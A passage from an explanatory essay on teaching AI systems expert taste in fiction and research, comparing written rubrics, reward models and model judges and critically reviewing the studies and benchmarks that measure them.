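The main attraction of rubrics is that they take less of an expert's time. In Ye and Benton's experiments, which used a language model as the expert, training a model directly on the expert's scores took up to roughly 100,000 scored outputs. A human editor would need 5,000 hours to score that many 1,000-word stories at three minutes each, but she could write a rubric in an afternoon. The developer can also read the rubric, argue with her about a line and change it the same day, which isn't possible with a reward model.

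The drawback is that the judge has only the list and its own reading of it. A story whose talkative narrator has good reason to explain himself would still lose four points. People also apply written rules inconsistently. Spangher and colleagues cite research by Ho in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Peer review among the inspectors reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

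### Measuring what the criteria miss

Spangher and colleagues set out to measure how much of people's shared preferences written criteria can capture. They gathered 2.8 million texts from seven domains: mathematics, software, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They used judgements communities had already made, such as upvoting a story, accepting a paper or giving a prize, rather than asking anyone for new ratings. The dataset covers 42 prediction tasks, but the main comparisons use the 28 for which the researchers had all the necessary models.

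They count 317 million preferences, but only about 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The rest are totals, and about 295 million of the 317 million come from engagement with news tweets and upvotes on jokes.

For each task, the researchers compared three ways of predicting which texts people had preferred:

- **Programs** check things a computer can count or run, such as paragraph lengths in a story or tests on a piece of code.
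- **Programs and written criteria** add the scores of a model judge that reads the whole text. For stories, the most useful criteria included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, and a rhythm that survives reading aloud.
- **The full model** is a version of Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, that learns from the texts and the recorded preferences directly.

The researchers used four automatic methods to propose criteria. In one, they showed a language model texts and their outcomes, asked it what separated the successful texts from the unsuccessful ones, and then showed it the cases its answers got wrong. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

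They scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. For upvotes on WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt, programs reached 0.609, programs with criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulable share is the part of the full model's lead over guessing that the criteria also achieve:

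$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.292} = 57\%$$

Programs alone reach 37%. Both percentages are shares of what one trained model could predict, not of readers' taste as a whole, so a better full model would lower them.

| Task | Who decided | Programs and criteria | Full model | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | Readers | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of papers | Other researchers | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
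| Acceptance by a machine-learning conference | Conference chairs | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Papers picked out for special presentation | Conference chairs | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Joke upvotes | Readers | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Wigleaf Top 50, a yearly list of very short fiction | Editors | 0.605 | 0.593 | no gap |

The results for jokes surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest things to put into words. One of the best single criteria was whether a joke misdirects the reader before its reveal. Mathematics had a gap as well, although people usually treat it as checkable. Votes on answers at a mathematics question site were only 74% articulable, and checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept.

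### Could the gap be an artefact?

The criteria might fall short because the search missed some good ones. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If nearly every animal in today's traps belongs to a species already on the list, few species remain to be found. Here the "species" are criteria. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of the last round's proposals that nobody had proposed before, and $G$ the improvement that the search has produced so far. The value still undiscovered should then be at most

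$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For story upvotes, $\mu$ was 0.367 and $G$ was 0.015, which gives 0.009. Even with that added, the criteria would reach only 0.674.

The bound assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. To test it, the researchers calculated the bound at each earlier round and checked whether later gains had stayed within it. A footnote reports 30 successes out of 30, but the detailed table shows 18, with two borderline cases and ten failures. Most failures came early in a search, and from the third round onwards the bound held 13 times out of 16. For stories, it held at the last three checks. Going from 8 criteria to 144 had also raised the AUC only from 0.607 to 0.665, with little sign of further improvement, so the automatic search does seem to have stopped finding useful criteria.

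However, no expert wrote a rubric for the study, and Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows a field's practice might supply what the search missed. For stories, a single missing criterion would have to be worth at least 22 times as much as the best round of the search, which is hard to believe. It is easier to imagine an editor writing a dozen good criteria that depend on each other and knowing when each applies.

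The full model might also owe its lead to cues unrelated to quality. For stories, the researchers listed 70 suspicious cues, including very short paragraphs and the number of quotation marks, and subtracted the part of the full model's score that these cues could predict. Its AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above that of the criteria. They tried this adjustment on thirteen tasks, and in ten of them the adjusted full model did no better than the criteria. They regard those ten results as uninformative because the subtraction also removes real quality that accompanies a cue. This is reasonable, but the evidence for a gap in those tasks is then much weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

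Posting time is the most serious problem for the story result. Time and position in the thread predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, higher than the full model achieved from the text of the stories. When the researchers added timing to the other cues they were controlling for, the gap fell from 0.097 to 0.037. When they instead compared only stories posted at similar points in a thread, the gap shrank by about 30%. There is probably a real gap for stories, but the 43% that remains after subtracting the 57% is likely too high.

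Another test suggests that what written criteria miss is less mysterious than the word "tacit" implies. A language model described each story in 60 words without knowing how many votes it had received. A model trained on all the descriptions reached 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the full stories. The descriptions therefore preserved 77% of the full-story model's advantage over written criteria. In a smaller run, flat plot summaries with all praise removed did almost as well as the original descriptions.

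So most of what readers responded to could be put into words, one story at a time, but nobody had managed to write a general list for turning such a description into a verdict. The editor has the same difficulty turning her reasons for choosing ending B into a rule.

### Expert selections were the easiest to put into words

Spangher and colleagues found that experts' choices were the easiest to capture with criteria, which suggests that tacit judgement isn't mainly something experts have. The median gap in AUC was 0.022 when editors or judges picked the best few from a pool, 0.044 when a gatekeeper accepted or rejected each item, and 0.047 for votes and other crowd measures. Crowd preferences had the larger gap in all six fields that allowed the comparison. Gaps also tended to grow with the number of people behind each decision (a rank correlation of 0.46).

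The researchers connect this with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group. They also suggest that people who select work for a prize or a front page favour qualities they can name, because they have to defend their choices. If that is right, a rubric may capture an editor's choices better than her readers' choices, and paying editors for comparisons is a poor way to learn the preferences that a large readership shares but cannot state.

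Another possible explanation for the missing gap on Wigleaf is that no model learned the editors' taste. Expert selections were the hardest for any model to predict, and a full model that has learned little can't do much better than the criteria. The Wigleaf data contains only 1,568 stories, and the version that read only the text scored 0.559. The full model for story upvotes trained on about 77,000, and when the researchers cut that to 6,000, its lead over the criteria fell from 0.137 to about 0.05. Spangher and colleagues report that, after they removed spurious cues, the gap did not depend on the amount of training data. This counts against the explanation in general but doesn't rule it out for Wigleaf.

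### What each kind of judge would choose

A gap in AUC matters to a developer only if it changes which outputs rank first. On 523 prompts with several human-written replies, the full model's top-ranked story was one of the upvoted ones 72.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the written criteria and an expected 54.2% for a random pick.

The researchers then mixed human stories with stories by language models and had both predictors rank them. Readers had not voted on the machine-written stories, so the researchers could only compare the two rankings with each other. The predictors ranked the same story first for a quarter of the 402 prompts. The full model's top story ranked 26 percentile points above average under the criteria, and the criteria's top story ranked 22 points above average under the full model. Jokes showed a similar difference, and mathematics answers showed none.

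Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting by written criteria loses more of the unstated preferences than selecting with the full model loses of what the criteria measure. This makes sense because the full model can pick up anything in the text, including what the criteria describe. But the difference is under five percentile points, with an error range of about one to eight.

The examples are more persuasive. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and got top marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice. The full model favoured a first-person account with no dialogue, which got top marks for voice but none for escalation or payoff. The same difference appeared across thousands of generated stories. The written criteria rewarded escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model rewarded rhythm,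 subtext, ambiguity and voice. A writing model trained only on the criteria could plausibly produce busy, well-plotted stories that all sound alike.

In the same experiment, however, the criteria ranked a human story first in 74% of the pools, compared with 55% for the full model, although only a quarter of the stories were by people. The full model was trained only on human writing, so it had not learned to penalise the faults of machine prose. It might therefore work less well than the criteria as a reward for training a language model, because the reward has to score machine prose.

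Spangher and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning, so nobody has settled this by training a model on each reward. They also trained each full model only once. They do not present the gap as proof of tacit knowledge, and some of the recorded choices, such as citations, measure attention rather than merit.

### Nine experts and their stated criteria

The automatic search does not show what happens when experts state the criteria themselves. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with three language-technology researchers and six people who worked in the IT industry. The nine had scored business proposals that AI systems had written from patents, rating each one on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about their background, how they assign scores on each dimension,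 and why they would give certain scores to some example proposals.

The researchers then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B give the same scores as each expert. They used model editing, which changes selected parameters to alter a particular response and is mostly used to correct facts. They first edited the model with an expert's background and a few proposals she had scored, then tried adding her stated criteria. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy, the share of scores that matched exactly, by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, rose for one and stayed the same for one. Adding the experts' reasoning about examples as well made the average drop 5.1 points.

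The published percentages imply between about 40 and 150 test scores per expert, so six of the seven drops in accuracy amount to only one, two or three scores each. The seventh, of 13 points, is about eight scores out of 60. If the criteria made no difference, seven or more drops among the eight experts whose accuracy changed would occur about 3.5% of the time. The criteria probably lowered accuracy in this set-up, but the data can't show precisely by how much.

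Lin and colleagues suggest that expert judgement depends on tacit knowledge that rules can't express. Their experiment can't distinguish that from several other explanations.

The experts described their criteria after they had scored the proposals, so they may have been rationalising, as the researchers acknowledge. Their standards may also have changed. When experts re-scored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The sample may have been small, since 37.5% could be three scores out of eight. An editor who wrote her rubric while she was ranking the endings might do better.

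The model may have been too weak to use the criteria. It matched the experts' innovativeness scores 4% of the time, which is worse than picking at random from a 20-point scale. It was probably using a different part of the scale from the experts, and a paragraph about what counts as innovative would not fix that.

The method was also unstable. One edit raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%, and six edits raised it to 25.4%, but further edits brought no consistent gain. The results depended heavily on which examples the researchers picked. Ordinary fine-tuning on the scores, with no stated criteria, reached 45.9% for one expert, compared with 20.3% for editing with background, but it did somewhat worse than editing for five of the nine experts.

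The biggest limitation is that no judge had the experts' criteria in its prompt, which is how developers use rubrics. A fairer test would give each expert's criteria to a strong model judge and compare its scores with those of the same judge without them, on proposals that the expert scored after writing the criteria down. The current result shows that editing stated criteria into a small model works poorly, but only hints that the criteria are a poor guide to the expert's judgement.

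### When the reasons are already in words

Ye and Benton's expert model wrote out its reasons before it scored each story. If rubrics fail only because experts can't explain their judgements, a rubric should have worked very well here.

The expert model also wrote the rubrics. It looked at ten stories, along with its own critiques and the attempts of a weaker judge, Qwen3-8B, and wrote instructions to make that judge agree with it more closely. The researchers produced 20 rubrics this way, kept the three whose scores best tracked the expert's, and trained a story-writing model on them. They measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

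| Scores for training came from | Stories by Qwen3-8B | Research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker judge with the expert's original instructions | 8% | 39% |
| The weaker judge with rubrics | up to 35% | about 35% |
| The weaker judge after fine-tuning on written critiques | 80–100% | 100% |

For stories, rubrics worked much better than no rubrics and needed only about 3,000 expert judgements, roughly a fiftieth of what direct training needed. Nearly all the benefit came from the first set, and rewriting the rubrics as the stories changed added little. For the research plans, where the judge was more capable to begin with, rubrics didn't help.

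Tacit knowledge can't easily explain a two-thirds shortfall when the expert has written out all its reasons. A page of instructions based on ten critiques leaves out most of what thousands of critiques contain, and the weaker judge may also have misapplied the instructions, as Ryle's chess player misapplies his maxims. Either problem could also have affected the nine experts' criteria. A developer whose rubric fails should try a stronger judge before concluding that the editor's taste can't be put into words.

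The experiment therefore supports written comments more than rubrics. The judge trained on critiques had examples of how the standard applied to thousands of stories, including the exceptions. It recovered about 80% of the improvement with as little as a twentieth of the expert judgements used in direct training, and all of it with a third. The comments in Apple's design study achieved much less, but there a model had to turn each one into a revised page. Human critiques may not work as well, since people can misreport their reasons.

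### A writing model trained on rubrics

The strongest case for rubrics in writing comes from Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*. They gave each of 19,000 writing requests its own rubric, so a request for a eulogy and a request for a product description had different criteria. A language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all of them in three steps:

1. It proposed 15 to 20 qualities that might matter for the request, with a reason for each.
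2. It merged overlapping ones until five to eight remained.
3. It described what a text would have to show to earn each range of scores.

The second step matters because two criteria that measure the same thing count it twice. If the editor's rubric gave points for "restraint" and again for "trusts the reader", restraint would quietly outweigh everything else. The reward for a text $y$ was its total score as a fraction of the maximum:

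$$r(q,y) = \frac{\sum_k s_k(y,q)}{\sum_k s_k^{\max}}$$

where $q$ is the request and $s_k$ the score on criterion $k$. The writing model also saw the rubric before it started, both in training and afterwards. A smaller model, trained on the 19,000 rubrics, wrote the criteria for new requests.

Zhao and colleagues tested the result on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests that a model judge scores. A model with four billion parameters improved from 0.681 to 0.863, and on literature and art from 0.64 to 0.84. Training the smaller model in different ways shows where the gain came from:

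| Training | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Demonstrations without rubrics | 0.725 |
| Demonstrations with rubrics written in one step | 0.719 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 |
| Demonstrations with rubrics written in three steps | 0.816 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 |

At the demonstration stage, rubrics written in one step were no better than having no rubrics, so writing them carefully matters a good deal. About three-quarters of the total gain came before reinforcement learning. The rubrics helped mostly as a way to choose the best of five demonstrations and to specify the model's goal, and less as a reward.

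However, the test favours this kind of training, because WritingBench also scores each text by criteria written for the request, and the trained model was given a rubric when it wrote. Its scores show that it became good at meeting explicit requirements, which is valuable for a grant application but may not be what makes a story worth reading.

Four human experts also rated the texts without knowing which system had written them. Their average scores rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model, and from 0.592 to 0.741 for a version with eight billion parameters. This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't just an artefact of using model judges. But the experts used the same criteria and scoring rules as the model judges, so a quality missing from the list could hardly affect their scores. It would have been more informative to ask which of two texts they would rather publish.

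In a further experiment, other models revised their own texts using rubrics from different sources. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.864 with the small model's rubrics and 0.838 with rubrics curated by people. Another model, LongCat, did best with the human rubrics. A developer may therefore not need an expert to draft a rubric, but still needs one to judge whether the draft describes good work.

Developers can also check a draft rubric against choices that experts have already made. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this for models that generate images and other media. A model drafts criteria to explain a recorded preference, and a judge then applies them to the same two outputs. If the judge doesn't reach the original choice, the system revises or discards the criteria. This catches rubrics that lead to a different choice from the expert's, but not ones that lead to the same choice for the wrong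 reason, such as "prefer the shorter ending".

### Criteria, choices or the expert herself

Some of the editor's requirements belong in a rubric from the start. For example, a story should keep to the requested point of view, stay consistent with its own facts and be about the right length. A model judge can check these requirements against the text, the editor would enforce them in nearly every story, and the developer can easily see when a requirement is wrong. It makes little sense to use hundreds of comparisons to teach a reward model a requirement that fits in a sentence.

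For the rest, the developer can measure whether a rubric is enough. The editor writes her criteria, then ranks 200 new pairs of endings without consulting the criteria. A strong model judge ranks the same pairs with the rubric, and a reward model trained on her earlier choices ranks them without it. With 200 pairs, each model's rate of agreement with the editor has a margin of error of six or seven points, so only a clear difference means much. If the judge with the rubric agrees with her about as often as the reward model does, the developer should use the rubric, because people can read and correct it. If the reward model agrees with her clearly more often, her choices contain something that the rubric leaves out, and the developer should check that it isn't length or another easy cue before training on it.

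A rubric may outperform a reward model only because the reward model has had too few examples. The upvote predictor needed tens of thousands of stories to reach its full lead, and few developers will buy that many comparisons from editors. On a small budget, critiques are a better purchase than more rankings if the developer can fine-tune its judge on them, though the evidence so far comes from a model used in place of a human expert.

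The two kinds of score can also be combined, with the rubric rejecting stories that break a firm requirement and the reward model ranking the rest. The rubric then doesn't have to choose between two competent stories, where the necromancer example suggests it would favour plot and dialogue over voice. It also rules out a story with an inconsistent narrator, even if the reward model would have scored it highly.

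Some decisions should stay with the editor. Spangher and colleagues suggest leaving tasks to people when neither criteria nor training can recover the judgement involved, and they name creative writing as a place where AI may never surpass people. The claim about creative writing is speculation that their measurements don't test. But they take a good reason for caution from Collins and Kusch, which is that a social group keeps changing what counts as a genuine love letter, partly so that nobody can produce one by following a formula. A rubric for fiction has the same weakness as such a formula. Once every model leaves its endings unexplained, editors will be the first to notice that an unexplained ending has started to look like a formula too.

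She doesn't have to read every story. The developer can send her the ones on which the rubric and the reward model disagree most, along with a few picked at random in case both make the same mistake. If she keeps overruling the rubric for a reason she can state, that reason should be added to the rubric. If she overrules it consistently but can't say why, her choices should go into the reward model's training data.

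## Testing whether learned preferences hold for creative work

Suppose the developer has trained a model on the fiction editor's choices, and its stories now get high scores from the reward model. The scores don't prove that the stories are good, or that the reward model could identify a good ghost story if the editor had only ranked stories about families. The developer needs to test each of these separately.

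| Question | Test that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does a reward model trained on general chat predict preferences in fiction? | Have it score pairs of stories that qualified readers have already judged, with no further training |
| Does a reward model trained on one genre predict preferences in another? | Train it on one genre, test it on others, and compare it with a reward model trained on those others |
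| Does optimising against a reward model produce work that qualified readers prefer? | Have readers compare stories from before and after the optimisation without knowing which is which |

### General reward models on creative writing

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench to test how well reward models compare two texts when neither contains obvious errors. They had 20 language models respond to writing requests in 51 categories, from fairy tales to eulogies, grouped into eight genres. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request.

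Eleven raters, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining responses from 0 to 3. They came from a professional annotation service, qualified by critiquing sample texts, and received eight hours of training. They had evaluated creative writing before but weren't necessarily editors or novelists. The test included a pair only if at least two of three raters agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

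Four standard reward models, which output a score without any reasoning, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models can reach 95% on RewardBench, a test that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude that RLHF mainly teaches reward models to detect errors.

The average includes one model of the four, RM-Mistral-7B, that scored 62.6% in English, well above chance on 1,200 pairs. Another, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure on poetry is weak evidence about models trained on general chat. Its English results are also nearly identical to those of a much larger model, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Without those two models, the average rises to 54.9%. That is still poor, so the results still support the basic finding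 that a reward model trained for general use is a weak guide to which of two competent pieces of writing is better.

The test probably doesn't control for length as thoroughly as intended. In English, the standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred texts and 593 for the rejected ones. These figures would be similar if the two texts in each pair were close in length. A reward model's bias towards long or short texts could therefore still raise or lower its score.

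### Reward models that reason before scoring

Ying and colleagues also tested three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, and 14 general language models that they prompted to pick the better text.

| Correct choices | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models (average of four) | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Prompted language models (average of 14) | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, with reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
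| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, with reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The paper's headline figure for reasoning, 81.8%, is one model's result in one language. The three reasoning models average about 65% across both languages. Two of them have seven billion parameters each but score 25 points apart in English, so something besides reasoning must matter a good deal. Among the prompted models, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English with its reasoning effort set to high, while Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% without a special reasoning mode. The discussion of the results also gives 62.5% as the best score for any bilingual reward model, which contradicts the table. Someone should reproduce the 81.8% result before developers rely on it.

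The scores also vary widely between genres. AceMath got 18.2% right on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, while Skywork-Gemma-2-27B got 81.8% on the same poems. Ying and colleagues take this variation as evidence that reward models rely on brittle, genre-specific patterns. But the percentages imply that there were only 11 pairs of Chinese poems, of which AceMath got two right and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B nine. The margin of error with so few pairs is about 30 points either way. The English samples were not much larger, with what seems to have been 23 pairs for scriptwriting and 25 for poetry. The genres may well differ, but the test is too small to show by how much.

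It also can't show whether a preference learned in one genre carries over to another, because nobody trained any of these reward models on only one of the test's genres.

### A test built from readers' votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses human-written stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and measures preference by upvotes. Spangher and colleagues found that votes depend heavily on timing, so *LitBench* pairs two stories only when the one with more upvotes was posted later and had less time to collect them. Both stories needed at least ten upvotes, and their counts had to differ by at least 25%. The longer story initially won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

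Reward models were trained on 43,827 preference pairs from before 2023 and tested on 2,480 later ones. The best reached 78% accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the language models that were only prompted, reached 73%, and small open models scored between 56% and 60%. How the data was prepared mattered more than how much of it there was. A small reward model trained on many more pairs, but without the precautions about timing, levelled off at about 65%.

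So reward models can learn a good deal about which stories readers prefer from examples of those preferences. The 78% probably overstates how well they would do on an editor's harder choices, though, because a story that overtakes an earlier one by a clear margin is likely to be an easy winner. Some later work also uses the benchmark in a way that doesn't test transfer. *EnGRICH* (2026), for instance, includes *LitBench*'s training pairs in its training data, so its score on the test pairs measures how well it learned the preferences of that same forum.

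When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model to write an explanation before its choice, its accuracy fell to 72%, the opposite of the effect reasoning had on WritingPreferenceBench. One possible reason is that the model learned from explanations written by GPT-4.1, which may have had little to do with why Reddit's readers voted as they did. Another is that WritingPreferenceBench's raters followed a detailed rubric, while Reddit's readers followed none. Written reasoning may help a model reproduce judgements based on written criteria and hinder it otherwise. Nobody has tested this, and the weak results of most reasoning models on WritingPreferenceBench are evidence against it.

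Fein and colleagues then tried their reward model on stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. For each of 40 prompts, they used it to score 64 stories, and 46 crowd workers compared the highest-scoring story with the lowest. The workers preferred the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The reward model's small margin is disappointing, since the best and worst of 64 stories should differ about as much as two stories from one model can. The reward model was trained on votes on human writing, so it may not have learned what makes one machine-written story worse than another. The crowd workers may also have had different tastes from Reddit's readers.

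### Stories on which readers disagree

Both benchmarks leave out close calls, which are often the interesting ones in fiction. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) included them in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models, four model judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score was based on how predictable the answer was to that model. All three kinds of score tracked people's ratings less well when the answers were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed.

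Some of that drop would occur even if the models were just as good on the difficult items. Suppose a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with the average human rating. If the researchers then keep only answers whose average ratings spread half as widely, the correlation falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 \times 0.5^2}} = 0.28$$

because there is less difference left to predict while the model's errors are as large as before. The result therefore doesn't prove that reward models have a special weakness on contested answers.

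Jiang and colleagues point out that reward models often give quite different scores to answers that people like equally well on average. If 13 of 25 editors prefer one ending and 12 prefer another, training on a large gap in reward would lead the model to write almost only the first kind. With 25 choices per pair, a developer can check whether the gap in scores shrinks as the editors' votes get closer to even.

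### Using a model as the judge

Panels of readers are slow and expensive, so developers often use a model judge instead. But the training that makes a model's writing more predictable may also lead the model to score predictable writing higher. A judge that went through the same training would then reward predictability instead of flagging it, and the error would be hard to notice.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this with two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The researchers had all seven copies write very short stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family. To measure how predictable the stories were, they calculated how much probability an outside model gave to each token. After training, OLMo-2's stories were 7–9% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's were 24–25% less.

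The trained judges were asked which of two stories was better. By the researchers' best estimates, no judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. The estimates are rough because there were only ten prompts, and growth of up to about five points is still possible on the pairs that differed most.

This is reassuring about one danger, but it doesn't mean that the judges have good taste, because the main experiment didn't compare their choices with people's. A judge whose taste was poor before training could have equally poor taste afterwards. The models were also small, with seven billion parameters each. Every pair compared stories from two different stages of training, so a preference for predictable writing is hard to separate from a preference for the output of a particular stage.

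A simpler test, which paired stories with copies whose words were in random order, revealed a worse problem. When asked which text was "more creative", the untrained models chose the real story 95% and 88% of the time. Every trained model failed. Most tended to pick whichever text came first, and Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. When asked which text was "better", all seven models chose the real story at least 88% of the time. But with that same question, they got only 50% to 70% of pairs right when one story answered the wrong prompt.

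A developer who wants to use a model judge for fiction should therefore start with tests that any reader would pass, such as telling a story from a scrambled copy. They should also show the judge each pair in both orders, check whether it favours longer stories, and ask separately whether each story fits its prompt. They should then compare the judge's choices with the editor's on the kind of stories it will judge, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on stories from Reddit but no better than chance on stories by GPT-4o. Current models are much stronger and may do better, but they still need this comparison, even if they scored well on last year's benchmark.

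### Research ideas as a second creative domain

Research offers a cleaner test of transfer than fiction because papers are sorted by field and date, and other researchers' reactions are on record. Tong and colleagues used 2.1 million papers to make about 720,000 pairs from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained models to predict which one from the titles and abstracts. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

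They also trained models on computer science papers alone to test whether the judgement carried over between fields. The table gives the results for a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Field tested | Before training | Trained on computer science only | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
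| Other fields | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% |

The model trained only on computer science improved in other fields by a third to a half as much as the model trained on all fields. Its gain in mathematics is small enough to be due to chance. An older model of similar size, Qwen2.5-32B, did just as well in the other fields after training on computer science alone. But some of the transfer may have nothing to do with taste. A model that learns to give the same answer in both orders will improve in every field, and this could be a large part of the gain for models that started out very inconsistent. One small model scored only 5.3% before training.

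Transfer across time looks better. Training the 30-billion-parameter model only on papers published through 2024 still raised its score on 2025 papers from 71.7% to 83.1%.

One objection is that citations measure popularity. A paper may collect them because its topic is fashionable or its authors are famous, and a dull paper with a useful dataset can be cited for years. Tong and colleagues define impact as the total number of citations a paper can expect, so popularity is part of the definition. They tried to rule out the simplest explanations with two checks. One compared papers that were linked to the same academic and came from the same quarter and subfield, and the other compared papers on closely matched topics. Training still helped in both, with improvements of 8 to 12 points.

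They also tested the trained model on other measures of a paper's reception. Its accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which of two papers peer reviewers had scored higher, and from 78.1% to 86.3% at predicting which had attracted more attention online. The online result doesn't answer the objection, because a model that had learned only popularity should also predict online attention well. The peer-review result is better evidence, because reviewers are supposed to judge the work itself. But reviewers may also like fashionable topics, so the model could have learned a mixture of quality and fashion that affects both reviews and citations.

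Tong and colleagues then used the judge as a reward for training a model to propose research ideas. Three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% when the reward came from a judge not trained on citations. Less than a third of the gain therefore came from what the judge had learned about citations, and the rest came from optimising against any reasonable judge. No human experts compared the ideas and nobody carried them out, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether researchers would want to pursue them.

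### One researcher's taste

Citations combine the reactions of thousands of people. Two later studies tried to learn the taste of individuals, which is closer to what a developer does when it hires one editor.

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers and three language models rate research ideas, with each researcher rating 2,000, and trained a separate reward model on each rater's ratings. Each researcher's own reward model predicted that person's choices best, at 76.6% for one and 80.0% for the other. The reward model trained on the other researcher's ratings came close, at 74.7% and 74.6% respectively. The reward models trained on language models' ratings scored between 46% and 67%, though those models also received a summary of the literature that the others did not, so the comparison isn't exact. The two researchers apparently had a lot of taste in common that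 the language models' ratings didn't reflect, which is a reason to be careful about replacing expert raters with model judges.

Gu and colleagues next trained a small model to write ideas for each researcher, using that person's reward model along with general quality checks. The two researchers compared its ideas with GPT-4.1's without knowing which model wrote which. One preferred the small model's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. The combined rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true rate could be 50%. In a further test judged by one of the language models, removing the general quality checks did far more damage than removing the learned taste.

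*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used much less data. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 comparisons between research proposals, and the system then predicted ten more for each researcher. It began with a general model of what people in the field value and adjusted it to each person. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so individual taste does vary. Yet the adjustment raised the average score only from 0.680 to 0.693, equivalent to about one of the 70 test choices.

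This suggests modelling an editor's taste by first learning what editors share, then adjusting for personal differences. Fifteen comparisons may be enough to show that an editor disagrees with her colleagues, but they are too few to show reliably how her taste differs.

### Higher scores and better work

Optimisation is a harder test of a reward model than prediction, because it exposes the model's errors. Earlier sections described one success, in which professional writers preferred the edits that a reward model had picked from 20 candidates. But picking from 20 candidates is mild optimisation, and reinforcement learning usually optimises much more strongly.

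Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, went further by testing the result on people. Their models comment on stories rather than write them, so the results apply to fiction only indirectly. They trained three reward models on human ratings of 1,920 comments. One scored whether a comment addressed the story's biggest problem, another whether it was specific to the story, and the third whether following it would improve the story. The stories these comments were about averaged 62 words. They then trained comment-writing models on three collections, including moral tales of about 300 words and Reddit stories of about 735.

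Five native English speakers with experience in writing or editing gave 600 of the comments scores out of five. The untrained model averaged 3.55 for overall constructiveness, and the model trained on all three rewards averaged 3.69. A model trained only on whether the comments would improve the story scored highest, at 4.01. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such training, averaged 3.19. So reward models that had learned from very short stories were still useful for much longer ones, and experienced raters noticed the improvement.

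The human ratings were necessary to judge the models. Training on all three rewards raised the average score for addressing the biggest problem from about 0.67 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but human ratings of the same quality rose only from 4.23 to 4.24. Readers noticed almost none of the apparent improvement. The scores alone also wouldn't have identified the best model, since the reward that produced it was only one of the three.

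### The love letter and the blind reader

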